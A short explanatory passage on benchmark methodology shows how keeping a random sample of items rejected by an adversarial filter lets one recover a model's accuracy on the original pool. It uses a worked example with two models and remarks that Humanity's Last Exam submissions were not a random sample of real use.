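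A benchmark maker who filters natural items can often recover a model's accuracy on the original pool with little extra work, by keeping a random sample of the rejected items. In the example with models A and B, the filter kept 20% of the items and rejected 80%. B scores 50% on the kept items and would score about 87.5% on a sample of the rejected ones, so its overall accuracy is $0.2\times50\% + 0.8\times87.5\%$, or 80%. A scores 0% and 100%, which also gives 80%. This figure estimates accuracy in real use only if the original pool was a random sample of real use. The submissions to Humanity's Last Exam were not such a sample, because they were written to defeat models.
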